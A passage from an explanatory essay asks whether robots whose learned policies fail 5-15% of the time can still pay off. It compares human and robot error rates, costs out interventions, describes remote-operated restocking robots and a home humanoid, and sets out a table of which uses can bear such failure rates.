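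A weakness in a learned policy could affect every robot in a fleet on the day a new object arrives. This is plausible, but it's hard to say how much weight to give it, because there is little public evidence of how often this happens. Agility's loose leg cables show that one design fault can affect several robots, but that was a hardware fault that appeared only after long use.

### People and existing machines

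In 2015, people were faster and more accurate than robots at warehouse picking. At Amazon's picking contest that year, the best robot sorted about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time. A person could do a more complex version of the task at about 400 items an hour with minimal errors, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016).

Robots are now much closer to humans in speed. Amazon's stowing robot works at 92% of the human rate. In a 2026 contest that Figure organised, its humanoids sorted 12,732 packages in ten hours and an intern sorted 12,924, according to Soha's Vietnamese-language article *Sinh viên đánh bại robot sau 10 tiếng thi phân loại*. The intern took breaks, while the robots took turns recharging. The totals don't show how many packages each side handled correctly. The roboticist Ayanna Howard noted that the robots still placed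 some packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and let packages fall off the belt.

Error rates for people are harder to find, but the order-picking study provides some. With paper lists, 28 people made 48 errors in 700 picks, or 6.9%. With indicator lights, 71 people made 41 errors in 1,775 picks, or 2.3%. With a third system, pick-by-point, people made 21 errors, or about 1.2% if they also made 1,775 picks.

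The human error rate with paper lists is therefore within the 5-15% range. If those errors were independent, about 30% of five-item orders would contain at least one. The study was partly about how quickly new employees adapt, so experienced workers might do better. A person who picks the wrong item may also not notice, and a customer then receives it, whereas a robot that closes its gripper on air can often detect the miss and try again.

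For jobs that hardly vary, learned policies compete mainly with conventional machines. Understanding AI reports that conventional automation already does most of the individual tasks that would justify extensive robot training. Learned policies are most useful where the objects or surroundings vary too much for conventional machines, but this variation also makes the policies fail more often.

People with good tools probably make fewer errors than a robot that fails 5-15% of the time. The robot can still be worth using if it costs much less or does work that nobody is available to do.

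### The cost of interventions

A robot saves labour only if fixing its failures takes less time than doing the work by hand. Let *h* be the time a person needs for one item and *c* the time a person spends on each failure, including finishing the item. The time saved per attempt is

*h* − *pc*

where *p* is the failure rate. The robot stops saving labour when *p* reaches *h*/*c*.

Suppose a robot makes 480 attempts in a shift and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix. The table compares a job that takes a person one minute per item with one that takes 15 seconds, about the pace of Amazon's human stowers.

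| Failure rate | Failures | Time spent on failures | Net time saved, one-minute job | Net time saved, 15-second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 48 minutes | 432 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 10% | 48 | 96 minutes | 384 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 15% | 72 | 144 minutes | 336 minutes | −24 minutes |

The robot saves most of the labour on the one-minute job even at a 15% failure rate, but on the 15-second job it saves no labour once the failure rate reaches 12.5%. At 10%, it saves 24 minutes on the 15-second job, which is worth $8 at a wage of $20 an hour and probably wouldn't pay for the robot. Understanding AI notes that a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it.

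Two minutes may be too high or too low. An autonomous forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) loaded 84 pallets in 303 minutes and needed 25 interventions. People controlled it for 13 minutes in total, or about 31 seconds per intervention. An ordinary worker could handle most of these interventions, but about a quarter required a forklift operator. The 13 minutes don't include any time someone spent watching the forklift or walking to it.

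The forklift also shows why an intervention rate needs a clear definition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as the average share of time that an intervention is active. By that definition, the forklift's rate was about 4%, although it needed about 30 interventions for every 100 pallets.

Taking over from a robot can also be harder than doing the task from the start. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. For every one of them, interventions took more effort than plain demonstrations, relative to the shortest way of doing the task. Only 52% to 70% of their corrections were better than what the robot was about to do. A supervisor may therefore need more than one attempt to fix a failure.

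### Shops with remote helpers

A maker can reduce the cost of interventions by having people help remotely. Since 2022, the Tokyo company Telexistence has put robots in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores to restock drinks, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. If a robot drops a can, a worker in Manila can use a virtual-reality headset to help the robot recover it.

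These workers step in about 4% of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. NVIDIA, whose chips the robots use, says they restock drinks automatically more than 98% of the time. A busy store restocks over 1,000 drinks a day, so workers would have to step in about 20 times a day at a 2% failure rate and about 100 times at 10%.

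Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots. If each robot needed help 4% of the time, 50 robots would keep two operators busy on average. The 4% may therefore be a share of attempts rather than of time, or operators may supervise 50 robots only in quiet periods. Both reported rates are below 5%, so the shops show that remote help can work, but not that it would be affordable at 15%.

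### Robots at home

Epoch AI argues that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at about $20,000. A US household that pays a cleaner the average $175 a week spends $20,000 in a little over two years. The robot could also work slowly, since it can work while its owner is out.

Epoch AI's claim directly challenges the argument, because a 10% failure rate is in the middle of the 5-15% range. But the claim is a forecast of demand, and 90% reliability could mean very different things in practice. A robot that does ten chores a day and fails at one of them has 365 failures a year. If each takes two minutes to put right, its owner spends about 12 hours a year on them, far less than the chores would take. If one failure in 58 damaged something, as at Amazon, the owner would also lose about six items a year. Most people would probably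 mind that damage much more than the other 359 failures, if those were as minor as a badly folded shirt.

1X's humanoid NEO, which also costs $20,000, could show what households will accept. When The Wall Street Journal tried it in 2025, it didn't complete any task without a remote operator, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks by itself in 2026, but that the quality won't be great at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that he has described the first shipments as an experiment in which customers help the robots learn.

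1X has limited what its NEO robot may do. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that cooking is blocked at first and that owners can mark rooms the robot must not enter. For chores NEO can't do yet, the owner books a session with a 1X employee and has to let that person connect. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee controls it. These arrangements help buyers understand what they are agreeing to, but they don't secure the agreement of visitors or small children.

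The Hindustan Times expects robots to start with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps at home. It cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that entertainment, research and data collection together accounted for over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Many buyers in these categories can tolerate frequent failures, and researchers may learn from them.

### Which uses can bear 5-15%

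Whether a 5-15% failure rate is acceptable for a given use depends mainly on how bad a failure can be, whether someone can undo it, whether anyone will notice it in time, and whether the people at risk have agreed to it. Severity matters most, because even a competent supervisor and a willing owner can't make hundreds of scalds acceptable, as they can with hundreds of crumpled shirts.

| Use | Bad but plausible failure | Recovery | Supervision | Consent | Can it bear 5-15%? |
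|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry in an empty room | Crumpled shirt | Fold it again | Owner checks later | Owner agreed | Yes |
| Stowing goods in a closed-off area | Broken item | Usually try again | Staff on call | Company accepts the loss | Yes, if damage is rare |
| Restocking drinks in a back room | Spilled drink | Usually possible | Remote operator | Shop agreed | Yes, if help is cheap |
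| Loading a dishwasher with glasses | Broken glass | Not for the glass | Owner may be out | Owner agreed, family may not have | Only if breakages are rare and someone clears up the glass |
| Cooking on a hot stove | Fire or burn | Often impossible | A person must stay close | Neighbours are also at risk | No, without independent protection |
| Sorting medicines for patients | Wrong dose | Only if noticed in time | Someone must check every dose | Patients may not know | No, unless the checks catch the errors |
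| Carrying boiling water near children | Severe burn | Impossible | Too slow to help | Children can't consent | No |

The same policy can have an acceptable failure rate in one setting and not in another. A robot arm that fails 10% of the time when shelving mugs could put away plastic ones after the café has closed, and a worker could pick up the dropped ones in the morning. The same arm should not hand hot coffee to customers, because a failure could burn someone.
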